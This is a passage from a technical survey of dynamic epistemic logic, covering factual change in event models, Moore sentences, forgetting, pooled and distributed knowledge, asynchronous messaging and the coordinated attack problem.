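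The two models also differ in when Cath loses her knowledge of p. In a KLTS, she loses it at the moment Ann secretly sets p. If Cath's program contains an action that she can perform only when she knows that she doesn't know whether p, that action becomes available at that moment, so she can use her own ignorance to detect a silent step. In the event model, she becomes unsure about p even if the actual event is "nothing happens", so she can't infer from her uncertainty that Ann has acted.

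An agent in a KLTS can only set an atom to a fixed value and always knows the result, so some changes have no counterpart among KLTS assignments. In one of van Ditmarsch and Kooi's examples, Bill turns over a coin under a cup without looking at it, while Anne considers it possible that he has done so. The postcondition for "heads" is "not heads", so if Bill didn't know which way up the coin was before he turned it, he still doesn't know afterwards.

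An outsider may also suspect nothing. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) describes an event in which one agent learns that p was true and has just become false, while the other is certain that nothing has changed. If Cath is the second agent and knew p, she goes on believing it. Her belief was knowledge before the event but is now false, even though nobody told her anything untrue. Her relation is no longer reflexive, so her attitude is KD45 belief.

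Once events can change facts, they can do almost anything. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that for nearly any two finite models, each with an actual world, some event turns the first into a model bisimilar to the second. When every agent considers the actual world possible, the proof is short:

1. Publicly announce a formula that describes the actual world so completely that only worlds bisimilar to it survive. Everyone now knows everything.
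2. Apply an event model with the same shape as the target, one event for each target world. Each event can occur anywhere, and its postconditions set the atoms to their values in that world.

van Ditmarsch and Kooi find this result both strong and weak. Any consistent specification is achievable, but for the same reason the present model puts no limits on the future unless a protocol restricts which events can occur.

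This freedom makes planning harder. A planner has to decide whether some sequence of the available events achieves a goal from a given starting model. According to results Maubert and colleagues collect, this problem is NP-complete for public announcements and PSPACE-complete for public events that may also change facts. It is undecidable in general, even when the preconditions don't nest knowledge operators and the postconditions don't mention knowledge.

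### Sentences that become false when someone hears them

Ann's sentence "p is true and you don't know it" involves no change in p. Call the sentence μ:

> μ = p ∧ ¬K_Bob p

As in the earlier examples, hearing μ separates {p} from ∅ for Bob, so he now knows p, and μ is now false. Ann has lost no information, since her links are unchanged and she knows why μ is now false. But an agent in a KLTS can send only what it knows, so if Ann's program requires her to send μ again, she cannot proceed.

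Bob can never know μ. If he did, he would know p. He would also know that he doesn't know p, and since whatever he knows is true, he wouldn't know p, which is a contradiction. When Ann tells him μ, he learns that it *was* true. But Cath can come to know μ if Ann tells her and not Bob, because μ then stays true.

The sentence is a version of one that the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed, "p, but I do not believe p". Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, shows how far the pattern extends. For a single agent whose knowledge obeys S5, the following conditions on a statement φ are equivalent:

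- The agent can never know φ.
- φ is equivalent to "φ, and the agent doesn't know φ".
- Whenever φ is true, announcing it changes the model.
- Whenever φ is true, announcing it often enough makes it false.

The link between the last two conditions comes from 2010 work by Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard. Yamada's theorem connects those conditions with the first two, which don't mention announcements.

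A sentence may stay true after one announcement and become false only after a second. Suppose a player knows that her score is 0, 1 or 2, and it is 2. A referee tells her, "Your score is at least 1, and for all you know it is one lower than it really is." This would be false if her score were 0, so she rules out 0. The sentence is still true, because she still considers 1 possible. When the referee repeats it, she rules out 1, because if her score were 1, she would already have ruled out 0 and the sentence would be false. She now knows that her score is 2, which makes the sentence false.

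Joining two Moore sentences with "or" can produce a sentence that an agent can know, even though she can know neither one alone. An example is "either p is true and you don't know it, or q is true and you don't know it". An agent who knows that at least one of p and q is true, but not which, can know this sentence, because in every world she considers possible, at least one of the atoms is true and she knows neither.

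With several agents, a statement can be unknowable to one of them because of what it implies about another. One of Yamada's examples, with the names used here, is "Ann knows p, and Bob considers it possible that she doesn't". Ann can believe this, but Bob can't. It is a Moore sentence for Bob, in which the fact he doesn't know is that Ann knows p.

Repeated announcements also behave differently with several agents. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (Yamada, 2026) studies announcements that everyone believes, whether or not they are true, using the earlier rule that keeps only links into worlds where the statement is true. The relations need only satisfy the two introspection principles. If a statement always becomes false after finitely many announcements, there is a single number N such that, in every model, the statement is false everywhere after N announcements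 and no agent has any links left. Everyone's beliefs are then inconsistent. In the score example, this happens the third time the referee makes the announcement, because it is then false and the player loses her last link.

Yamada also proves that with two or more agents, a statement can change the model every time someone truthfully announces it, yet remain true after any finite number of announcements. The counterexample is an infinite tree whose root has branches of every finite length. Each announcement cuts off the branches with no steps left, but some branches always remain. This can't happen in a finite model, because each informative announcement removes at least one link. A single agent always rules out worlds with the same atoms together, so a statement with n atoms can change the agent's beliefs at most 2ⁿ times. A proof in the checker Lean accompanies the paper.

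The property that still holds with several agents involves common belief. The statements that change the model whenever they are true are exactly those equivalent to "φ, and φ is not common belief".

### Forgetting

Neither Cath nor Ann has forgotten anything in these examples. Ordinary product update couldn't make them forget, because it has perfect recall, meaning that once an agent can tell two pasts apart, it always can. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a game-theoretic result that splits perfect recall into three separate requirements: a player remembers her own moves, keeps the knowledge she once had, and can always tell past, present and future apart. Bob's program loses knowledge it once had because it stores only the latest message. A program that kept every message could still lose track of its own moves.

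Modeling forgetting as an update requires adding possibilities. According to *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge*, van Ditmarsch, Herzig, Lang and Marquis proposed a logic in 2008 in which an agent can forget what it knows about an atom. In *Forgetting complex propositions*, Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues (2015) extend forgetting from atoms to compound statements. To make an agent forget whether p, they keep the original model and add two copies, one with p false in every world and one with p true. Two worlds are linked for the agent, whichever copies they are in, if the original worlds were linked. The actual world stays in the unchanged copy, so the facts don't change.

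Suppose Cath knows that the world is {p} and forgets whether p. She then considers {p} and ∅ possible, and still knows that q is false. The same model results if nothing happens but Cath can't tell this apart from p becoming false or p becoming true. Forgetting a fact and suspecting that someone has secretly changed it therefore leave her with the same present knowledge. Fernández–Duque and colleagues use event models of this kind to obtain a complete proof system.

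The resemblance also shows a weakness in this account as a theory of memory. Let p mean that the code to a safe is odd, and q that Cath's notebook lists it as odd. Cath knows both. After she forgets whether p, she considers {p, q} and {q} possible, so she still knows q but no longer knows that the notebook is right. Someone who forgets a code usually remembers that the notebook is reliable, and can look the code up. Cath loses the connection between p and q as well as the value of p because the update changes only p in the copies. Bob forgets differently under his one-message program. His local state is the same in two histories, so he loses whatever distinguished them, including any connected facts.

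Forgetting a compound statement has no unique result. Suppose an agent knows that p and q are both true and forgets whether "p and q" is true. She must now consider a world possible in which at least one is false. The smallest change makes only one of them false, but it could be either:

| Atom made false in the new copy | Worlds she considers possible | What she still knows |
|---|---|---|
| p | {p, q}, {q} | q |
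| q | {p, q}, {p} | p |

In this logic, a statement is true after forgetting only if it is true under every choice. It is therefore certain that the agent still knows p or still knows q, but not certain which. If her beliefs were consistent and the forgotten statement could have been true or false, she ends up knowing neither that statement nor its negation.

Forgetting *that* something is true is weaker than forgetting *whether* it is true. If Cath knows that p is false, she loses this knowledge if she forgets whether p, but may keep it if she forgets that p, since she never knew p.

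An agent may also give up a belief for a reason. In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Alice believes she locked her office until Bob tells her that the door might be open. Because she had ruled out worlds where the door is open, her update adds them. If she had already been unsure, Bob's remark would have changed nothing. After the update, she remembers her earlier belief but no longer holds it.

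## Synchronised and delayed communication

When Ann whispers to Bob in a KLTS, her output and his matching input happen as one step. Neither program can advance without the other, so there is no state in which Ann has sent the message and Bob is still waiting for it. They therefore can't disagree about whether it got through. The sender of an e-mail, by contrast, carries on without knowing when, or whether, anyone will read it.

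In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Communication Actions*, Benevides and Lima (2019) interpret each synchronised step as a private event model. In their example, a teacher messages two students and waits for homework, and one student doesn't know whether the other has received the message or replied. A designer could list every order of sending, receiving and replying for two students, but hardly for 100. A process algebra generates these orders automatically. Benevides and Lima leave out common knowledge because it would complicate their proofs, although synchronisation affects common knowledge more than it affects anything else.

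### What a broadcast makes common knowledge

When Ann sends an atom to several receivers in one step, which Aldini and Fusco's rule allows, it becomes common knowledge among them. The same is true of any factual message ψ, meaning one that contains no knowledge operators:

1. ψ is true in the actual world, because Ann can send only what she knows.
2. A receiver's links from a world where ψ is true now lead only to worlds where ψ is true.
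3. By induction on its length, any chain of receivers' links that starts at the actual world therefore stays among these worlds.
4. The message changes no atoms and ψ is factual, so ψ is still true in all of them afterwards.

The last step fails for "p is true and Bob doesn't know it", which the message itself makes false.

This argument doesn't cover Ann, whose links stay the same. In the earlier example where she knows whether p only if q is true, Bob learns p from her but considers it possible that she doesn't know it. So p isn't common knowledge between them, even though they took part in the same step. Sending K_Ann ψ instead of ψ solves the problem. The receivers' links from worlds where Ann knows ψ then lead only to worlds where she knows ψ, and so do Ann's own links, by positive introspection. Every chain of these links that starts at the actual world therefore stays among worlds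 where ψ is true.

A KLTS also produces common knowledge where it shouldn't. If Ann tells Bob p and later tells Cath p, their relations end up the same as after a broadcast, even under Aldini's original rule of one receiver per message. So p is common knowledge between Bob and Cath, although neither took part in the other's conversation with Ann, because messages in a KLTS are semi-private. In this model, the father of the muddy children would achieve as much by speaking to each child separately as by speaking to them together. Synchronising the receivers therefore makes no difference to the final result when the message is factual.

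### Pooling what a group knows

Agents can also exchange everything they know at once, which Ågotnes and Wáng call resolving distributed knowledge. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) presents Ågotnes and Wáng's logic before modifying it. When a group resolves its knowledge, each member's new relation is the intersection of all the members' old relations. A member keeps a link between two worlds only if nobody in the group could tell them apart. Agents outside the group keep their links. Since an intersection of equivalence relations is an equivalence relation, the resulting model is always S5.

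In a reading event, some agents gain access to what others know, and this access need not be mutual. A reading map α assigns to each agent a the set α(a) of agents whose information a reads, which always includes a. Agent a's new relation is the intersection of the old relations of everyone in α(a), so it is again an equivalence relation. Shi (2025), in *Logic of (Common or Distributed) Knowledge*, takes this definition from Baltag and Smets, who call such events semi-public because everyone knows who reads whom, but not what the readers learn. Resolution is the special case in which every member of a group reads every other member.

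Suppose p and q are both true, Ann knows only whether p, and Bob knows only whether q. The table compares the two kinds of exchange:

| | Ann's cells | Bob's cells | Common knowledge in {p, q} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | {{p}, {p, q}}, {∅, {q}} | {{q}, {p, q}}, {∅, {p}} | neither p nor q |
| After Ann and Bob resolve | four cells of one world | four cells of one world | p and q |
| After only Ann reads Bob | four cells of one world | {{q}, {p, q}}, {∅, {p}} | q |

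Before the exchange, the only link from {p, q} that Ann and Bob both have leads back to {p, q}. The agents therefore have distributed knowledge of both atoms, and resolving turns this into common knowledge. If only Ann reads, Bob still doesn't know whether p, but he knows that Ann now knows whether p and whether q.

Not everything a group has distributed knowledge of can become common knowledge. Before the exchange, Ann and Bob also have distributed knowledge that p is true and Bob doesn't know it. Once they pool what they know, Bob knows p, so that statement is false.

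Two KLTS messages, p from Ann and q from Bob, would have the same effect here as resolving. But a single message doesn't always convey everything a sender knows. If Ann knows that p and r are both true and sends Bob "p and r", he can tell worlds where both are true from all others, but the message doesn't help him tell those other worlds apart. If he read her instead, he would gain every distinction she can make. To give him the same distinctions in a KLTS, she has to send p and r separately.

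Two axioms reduce what a group H will know after a group G resolves to what agents know beforehand:

- If G and H have a member in common, then H will have distributed knowledge of φ if and only if G and H together already have distributed knowledge that φ will be true after G resolves.
- If they have no member in common, then H will have distributed knowledge of φ if and only if H already has distributed knowledge that φ will be true after G resolves.

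Both assume that every agent notices when G resolves, since otherwise H could not infer what is true now from knowing what will be true *after* that event. Together with axioms for distributed knowledge and the other connectives, they make the logic complete.

Shi also lets an agent read what a group commonly knows. In his example, Bob and Carter are a team in a 52-card game. Each has 25 cards, they share one more that both can see, and Alice holds the last. Alice looks at the shared card, and Bob and Carter each look at hers. Bob can now work out that Carter holds the 25 cards Bob hasn't seen, and Carter can work out Bob's hand the same way. The whole deal becomes common knowledge between them, while Alice still can't tell how the other 50 cards are divided.

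Here Bob and Carter commonly know everything that Alice knows, and this follows from the reading map alone. Both of them read Alice, so after the event each of their links is also an old link of Alice's. By transitivity, any chain of these links joins two worlds that Alice couldn't tell apart before the event. Bob and Carter's common knowledge didn't separate these worlds either, so Alice still can't tell them apart after reading what they commonly knew. Whatever she now knows is therefore true in every world such a chain can reach.

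If reading itself may be secret, an event model can represent several possible reading maps. Shi then requires an agent to read the same information in any two events she can't tell apart. Without this condition, her relation in the product might not be symmetric. Suppose she reads Bob in event e but not in event f, and can't tell e from f. Her links from e to f would then depend on the finer relation she gets by reading Bob, while her links from f to e would depend on her old relation.

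### Messages that wait in a queue

Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2025), in *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages*, treat sending and receiving as separate events. Every message is sent to all agents, and each agent reads the messages in the order they were sent, at her own pace. A history lists the messages and readings so far. For example, "p, Ann" means that p was sent and then Ann read it. A history is executable in a world if nobody reads a message before it is sent and every message is true there when it is sent.

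An agent considers a world and a history possible together under three conditions:

- She couldn't tell the world from the actual one at the start.
- The messages in the history are exactly those she has actually read so far, and she has read them all in it.
- The history is executable in that world.

After the history "p, Ann", Ann considers three histories possible: "p, Ann", "p, Ann, Bob" and "p, Bob, Ann". Bob has read nothing, so he considers only the empty history possible.

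In the earlier case, Ann knows p and Bob knows q. The message "p or q" goes out, and Ann reads it before Bob does. If they had heard it together, it would be common knowledge. But Bob considers it possible that p is false and Ann hasn't read the message, in which case she would consider it possible that p and q are both false. Bob therefore doesn't know that Ann knows "p or q", even though both have read it.

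Delay also allows a message to become false before anyone reads it. Suppose p is sent, followed by "Ann doesn't know p". The second message is true when it is sent, because Ann hasn't read the first. By the time she reads the second, it is false. If she had read p immediately, nobody could have sent the second message.

Both introspection principles hold after every history, but the principle that whatever an agent knows is true can fail as soon as a message is sent. After the history "p, Ann", Bob is certain that Ann has read nothing, although she has read p. The relation between histories isn't reflexive, because agents ignore messages they haven't read. It isn't symmetric either. Balbiani and colleagues concede that their operator is "more like one of consistent belief", but they keep the word "knowledge" because, when the history is empty, whatever an agent knows is true.

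They contrast this with a semantics that Knight, Maubert and Schwarzentruber published in 2019, in which agents allow for messages they haven't read. The relations are then equivalence relations and knowledge is S5. But no agent can know that another doesn't know whether p, since the other may already have learned it from a message. The definition could also become circular. What Ann knows depends on which unread messages could have been sent, but only true messages can be sent, and a message may be about what Ann knows. Knight and her colleagues avoid the circularity by restricting either the models or the language, and they give no axioms. In Balbiani and colleagues' 2025 logic, the circularity can't arise because the histories an agent considers possible contain only messages she has already read.

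Their main result is a complete set of axioms for the formulas that are true after every history, provided there are at least two agents. Unlike in the logic of event models without common knowledge, one can't rewrite these formulas without the operators for sending and reading. For example, "Ann has no message to read" is always true when the history is empty but can be false after a message, and no formula about knowledge alone behaves this way.

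The proof uses a formula that is true only when the history is empty. It consists of two statements: no agent has anything left to read, and every agent knows this. Neither is enough by itself:

- After "p, Ann, Bob", nobody has anything left to read, but Ann doesn't know this, because for all she knows Bob hasn't read p.
- After p goes out and before anyone reads it, every agent is certain that nobody has anything to read, but they are all wrong.

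With this formula, an additional rule reduces truth after every history to truth at the start. If one can prove, for every sequence of messages and readings, that φ is true after that sequence whenever the history was empty before it, one may infer φ. The rule has infinitely many premises, so proofs can be infinite. With a single agent, no formula describes the empty history, because no formula changes truth value when a trivial message is sent and the agent reads it. Balbiani and colleagues leave the single-agent case open.

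### Sharing that outsiders don't notice

In Balbiani and colleagues' 2026 logic, groups again pool their knowledge, but agents outside the group no longer notice. A history is a sequence of groups that have pooled their knowledge. An agent can't distinguish two histories that differ only in exchanges she took no part in. When she takes part in an exchange, she also learns what the other members know about earlier ones.

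An agent can't distinguish two combinations of a world and a history when she can't tell the histories apart and nobody whose information has reached her, directly or through others, could tell the worlds apart at the start. Indistinguishable histories always give her information from the same people, so this relation is an equivalence relation. All the S5 principles hold after every history, including the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. Unlike in the 2025 logic, agents here allow for exchanges they haven't noticed.

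Suppose Ann and Bob share what they know about p and q while Cath is elsewhere. Cath considers it possible that they haven't shared, so she doesn't know that Ann now knows q. The second of the two axioms above therefore fails. The first also fails. Just before sharing, Ann and Bob have distributed knowledge that Ann won't know r immediately afterwards, but once they have shared, Bob can't rule out that Ann has since shared with Dan, who knows r.

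S5 again makes it hard to know that someone else is ignorant. Even if nobody has shared anything yet, Cath can't know that Ann doesn't know q, because Ann and Bob might already have talked.

Agents can remain uncertain about what others know even after each of them has all the information. In an example with four agents, Ann, Bob and Cath share first, then Bob, Cath and Dan, and then Ann, Bob and Dan. Each of them now has everything that any of them knew at the start. Cath missed the last exchange, though, and for some fact p she doesn't know that Ann knows that Dan knows p. She learns this only when she shares with Ann and Bob again. Balbiani and colleagues show that with three or more agents, no number of such partial exchanges guarantees that another will add nothing. A single exchange that includes everyone makes it common knowledge that they all have the same information.

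This logic also has a complete axiom system with an infinitary rule. To show that an agent knows something after a history, the rule requires a premise for each of the infinitely many histories she can't distinguish from it. Balbiani and colleagues don't know whether a finitary system exists or whether an algorithm can decide which formulas are satisfiable. Their language doesn't yet include common knowledge.

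### Why the generals never attack

The coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses analyse, shows how uncertain delivery affects common knowledge. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

Let the generals be Ann and Bob, and let p be "Ann proposes to attack at dawn". If p is true, she sends Bob a message saying so. Each then acknowledges every message that arrives. In the diagram, wₙ is the world where exactly n messages have arrived and the next one is lost, and v is the world where Ann makes no proposal:

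```
v: ∅ ——Bob—— w0: {p} ——Ann—— w1: {p} ——Bob—— w2: {p} ——Ann—— …
```

Bob can't tell v from w0 because he receives nothing in either. Ann can't tell w0 from w1 because she receives no acknowledgement in either. In w1, Bob knows p. In w2, Ann knows that he knows it, and in w3, Bob knows that she knows that he knows it. Each delivery adds a level of knowledge, but p never becomes common knowledge because a chain of indistinguishability links always leads back to v, where p is false.

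A cleverer exchange of messages wouldn't help. Assume that each general's local state consists of what she knew at the start, the time, and the messages she has received, and that her program determines what she does from this. Assume also that any message may get lost without its sender noticing. Then, from any run, a chain of links leads to a run with the same start in which no message has arrived. The proof is by induction on the number of messages that have arrived by a given time:

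1. If no message has arrived, there is nothing to prove.
2. If n + 1 messages have arrived, consider the last one, and suppose Ann sent it to Bob. Compare the actual run with one that is the same up to that moment, except that this message gets lost and no later message arrives.
3. Ann has received the same messages at the same times in both runs, so she can't tell them apart.
4. Only n messages have arrived in the other run, so by the induction hypothesis a chain leads from it to a run with none. Adding Ann's link gives a chain from the actual run.

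Anything that is common knowledge after the messages have arrived would therefore have been common knowledge at that time even if none had arrived. Messages can add to what each general knows, but they can't create common knowledge.

The same steps show that the generals can't coordinate. Suppose their plan guarantees that neither ever attacks alone, and suppose there is a run in which both attack. If the last message to arrive had been lost, its sender would have had the same local state and would still have attacked, so the other general would have attacked too. Removing the messages one at a time leads to a run in which both attack and no message arrives. So if they won't attack when no message arrives, they never attack.

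Uncertain delay can have the same effect even if no message is ever lost. In an example from Halpern and Moses, a message arrives either immediately or after exactly one second, and both parties know this. If Ann sends the message at noon, then one second later she knows that Bob has it. But Bob doesn't know when she sent it. It may have arrived immediately, so he has to wait another second before he knows that she knows he has it. For all Ann knows, the message took a second to reach him, so she doesn't know that he knows this until two seconds after noon. Each further level takes more time, and they never reach common knowledge. If they had synchronised clocks and the message said "sent at noon", its content would be common knowledge after one second.

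Event models can represent uncertainty about timing too. Goubault and Rajsbaum (2018), in *Models of fault-tolerant distributed computation via dynamic epistemic logic*, study processes that communicate through shared memory, where each process writes a value and then reads what is there. Each possible schedule is an event. With two processes, P and Q, there are three schedules in one version of the model: P goes first, Q goes first, or both write before either reads. A process that goes first sees only its own value, and otherwise it sees both. This gives another chain:

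```
P first ——Q—— together ——P—— Q first
```

If P goes first, P knows that it did, but Q can't tell whether P went first or both went at the same time. The order therefore never becomes common knowledge, even though both processes finish and no value gets lost.

The generals' argument depends on a possible run in which the message hasn't arrived but the sender's local state is the same as if it had. Synchronised steps rule out such a run, because Ann's program advances only when Bob's does. A KLTS therefore assumes synchronisation that no protocol could establish over an unreliable channel. A proof in a KLTS that two programs reach common knowledge doesn't show that they would do so on a network that can lose messages.

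A designer can model the channel as a third agent that receives p from Ann in one step and passes it to Bob in a later one. This adds a delay but leaves Ann with no uncertainty about delivery. As soon as the channel passes p on, Bob's relation changes, and Ann knows that he knows whether p, without any acknowledgement.

The extra atom m, which earlier represented a suspected announcement, solves this problem if the channel rather than Ann sets m and sends Bob "m and p". In the actual world, {m, p}, Bob then knows p, but Ann can't tell this world from {p}, where Bob can't rule out ∅. As with the generals, these links connect the actual world to one where p is false, so p isn't common knowledge for Ann and Bob.
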